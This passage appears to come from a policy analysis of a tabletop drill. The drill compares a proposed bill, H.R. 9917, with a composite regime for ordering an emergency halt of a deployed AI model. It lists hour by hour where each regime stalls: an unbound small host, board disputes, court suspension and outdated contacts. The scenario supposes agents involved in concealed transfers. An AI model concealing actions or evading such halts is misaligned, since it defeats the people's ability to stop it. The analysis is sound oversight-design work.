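| Saturday 8 a.m. (14) | The Secretary lands. **Stall:** lawyers doubt that a covered incident "has occurred" | A cloud company's traffic records confirm the transfers |
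| Saturday 9 a.m. (15) | Analysts keep working | Two members sign the order |
| Saturday 2 p.m. (20) | Analysts keep working | The developer and two hosts stop. **Stall:** the small host doesn't answer |
| Saturday 10 p.m. (28) | Analysts rule out a logging fault | Test requests show that the small host is still running the model |
| Sunday 2 a.m. (32) | The Secretary orders the developer to stop. **Stall:** the rival chief executives give opposite instructions | Officials reach the small host's night manager, who unloads the model. **The halt is complete** |
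| Sunday 2 p.m. (44) | Engineers decide to obey the order | The halt continues |
| Sunday 7 p.m. (49) | The developer and two hosts stop. **Stall:** the small host waits for its lawyers | The halt continues |
| Sunday 8 p.m. (50) | One side of the board petitions the Secretary and asks a court to suspend the order | One side of the board asks a court to suspend the order |
| **Monday 6 a.m. (60)** | **The criminal has enough passwords** | The agents stopped 28 hours ago |
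| Monday 9 a.m. (63) | The small host is still running the model | A deputy extends the halt for up to 72 hours |
| Monday 10 a.m. (64) | The small host stops. **The halt is complete** | The halt continues |
| Tuesday noon (90) | The court refuses to suspend the order | The court refuses after a hearing |
| Tuesday 2 p.m. (92) | The developer's repair passes its tests | A laboratory confirms the repair. **Stall:** the board has 24 hours to object |
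| Tuesday 6 p.m. (96) | The model is off, and no one has to decide until Friday | The model is off until Wednesday afternoon at the latest, unless the board objects |

#### Where H.R. 9917 stalls

The Secretary's absence did not delay the order in this scenario, though it looks like the worst failure. Analysts were still working on the evidence 14 hours after she landed. A standing delegation would be worth having, and the law that created the department generally lets the Secretary delegate her functions. But delegation would not have produced an earlier order here unless the deputy had been willing to act on weaker evidence.

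A bolder Secretary wouldn't have been enough either. The bill sets no standard of proof, so she could have relied on the traffic records and signed at hour 18, after four hours of consultation. Given the same internal dispute, the developer would then have stopped at hour 35. The small host would still have waited until Monday morning for its lawyers, because it doesn't meet the bill's revenue test and so isn't bound by it. The largest cloud companies might meet that test.

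Binding every host is the only single change that would have made the bill work. If the small host had stopped with the others at hour 49, the halt would have been complete with 11 hours to spare. A discussion exercise could easily miss this, because the players would probably spend most of their two hours on the Secretary's flight and the boardroom dispute.

The court challenge was also more likely to succeed than the table suggests. The bill doesn't say that an order stays in force during a court case. Judges can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, so a temporary ruling on Sunday night could have brought the model back. The company's lawyers would also have had a serious argument, since the bill covers concealment by the model and they could say that the criminal was the one concealing something.

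#### Where the composite stalls

The composite takes 15 hours from the alert to the order and another 17 to stop the last host. The bill takes 32 hours for each of these stages. Most of the composite's delay after the order comes from the small host, whose listed contact had left the company. One call-out test before the crisis would have found the outdated contact.

The court challenge also exposes a gap in the composite. Two law firms each claim to represent the developer, and no rule settles which one the judges should hear. The court could hear both, but it shouldn't treat either side's consent as the company's until somebody resolves the dispute.

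After the repair passes its tests, the developer could lose another day of business to the 24-hour objection period. The board could shorten the period by voting early, but its members would need to be on call, so they belong on the call-out list with everyone else.

The comparison favours the composite because the scenario contains the failures it was designed to handle. In a real drill, someone who had no part in the design should choose the surprises. For example, if four of the five panel members were cut off, the composite would lack a quorum and could not issue an order, while the bill would work as before.

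The organisers should also run drills in which the right decision is not to order a halt. Suppose the alert came from a logging fault and the agents had sent nothing unusual. Both designs would pass this drill, because the cloud company's records wouldn't support the alert, so the panel would leave customers connected, and the Secretary would have no reason under the bill to issue an order. At least half the runs should be false alarms like this one, and the players shouldn't know which kind they have been given, or they will learn that ordering a halt is always the right decision.
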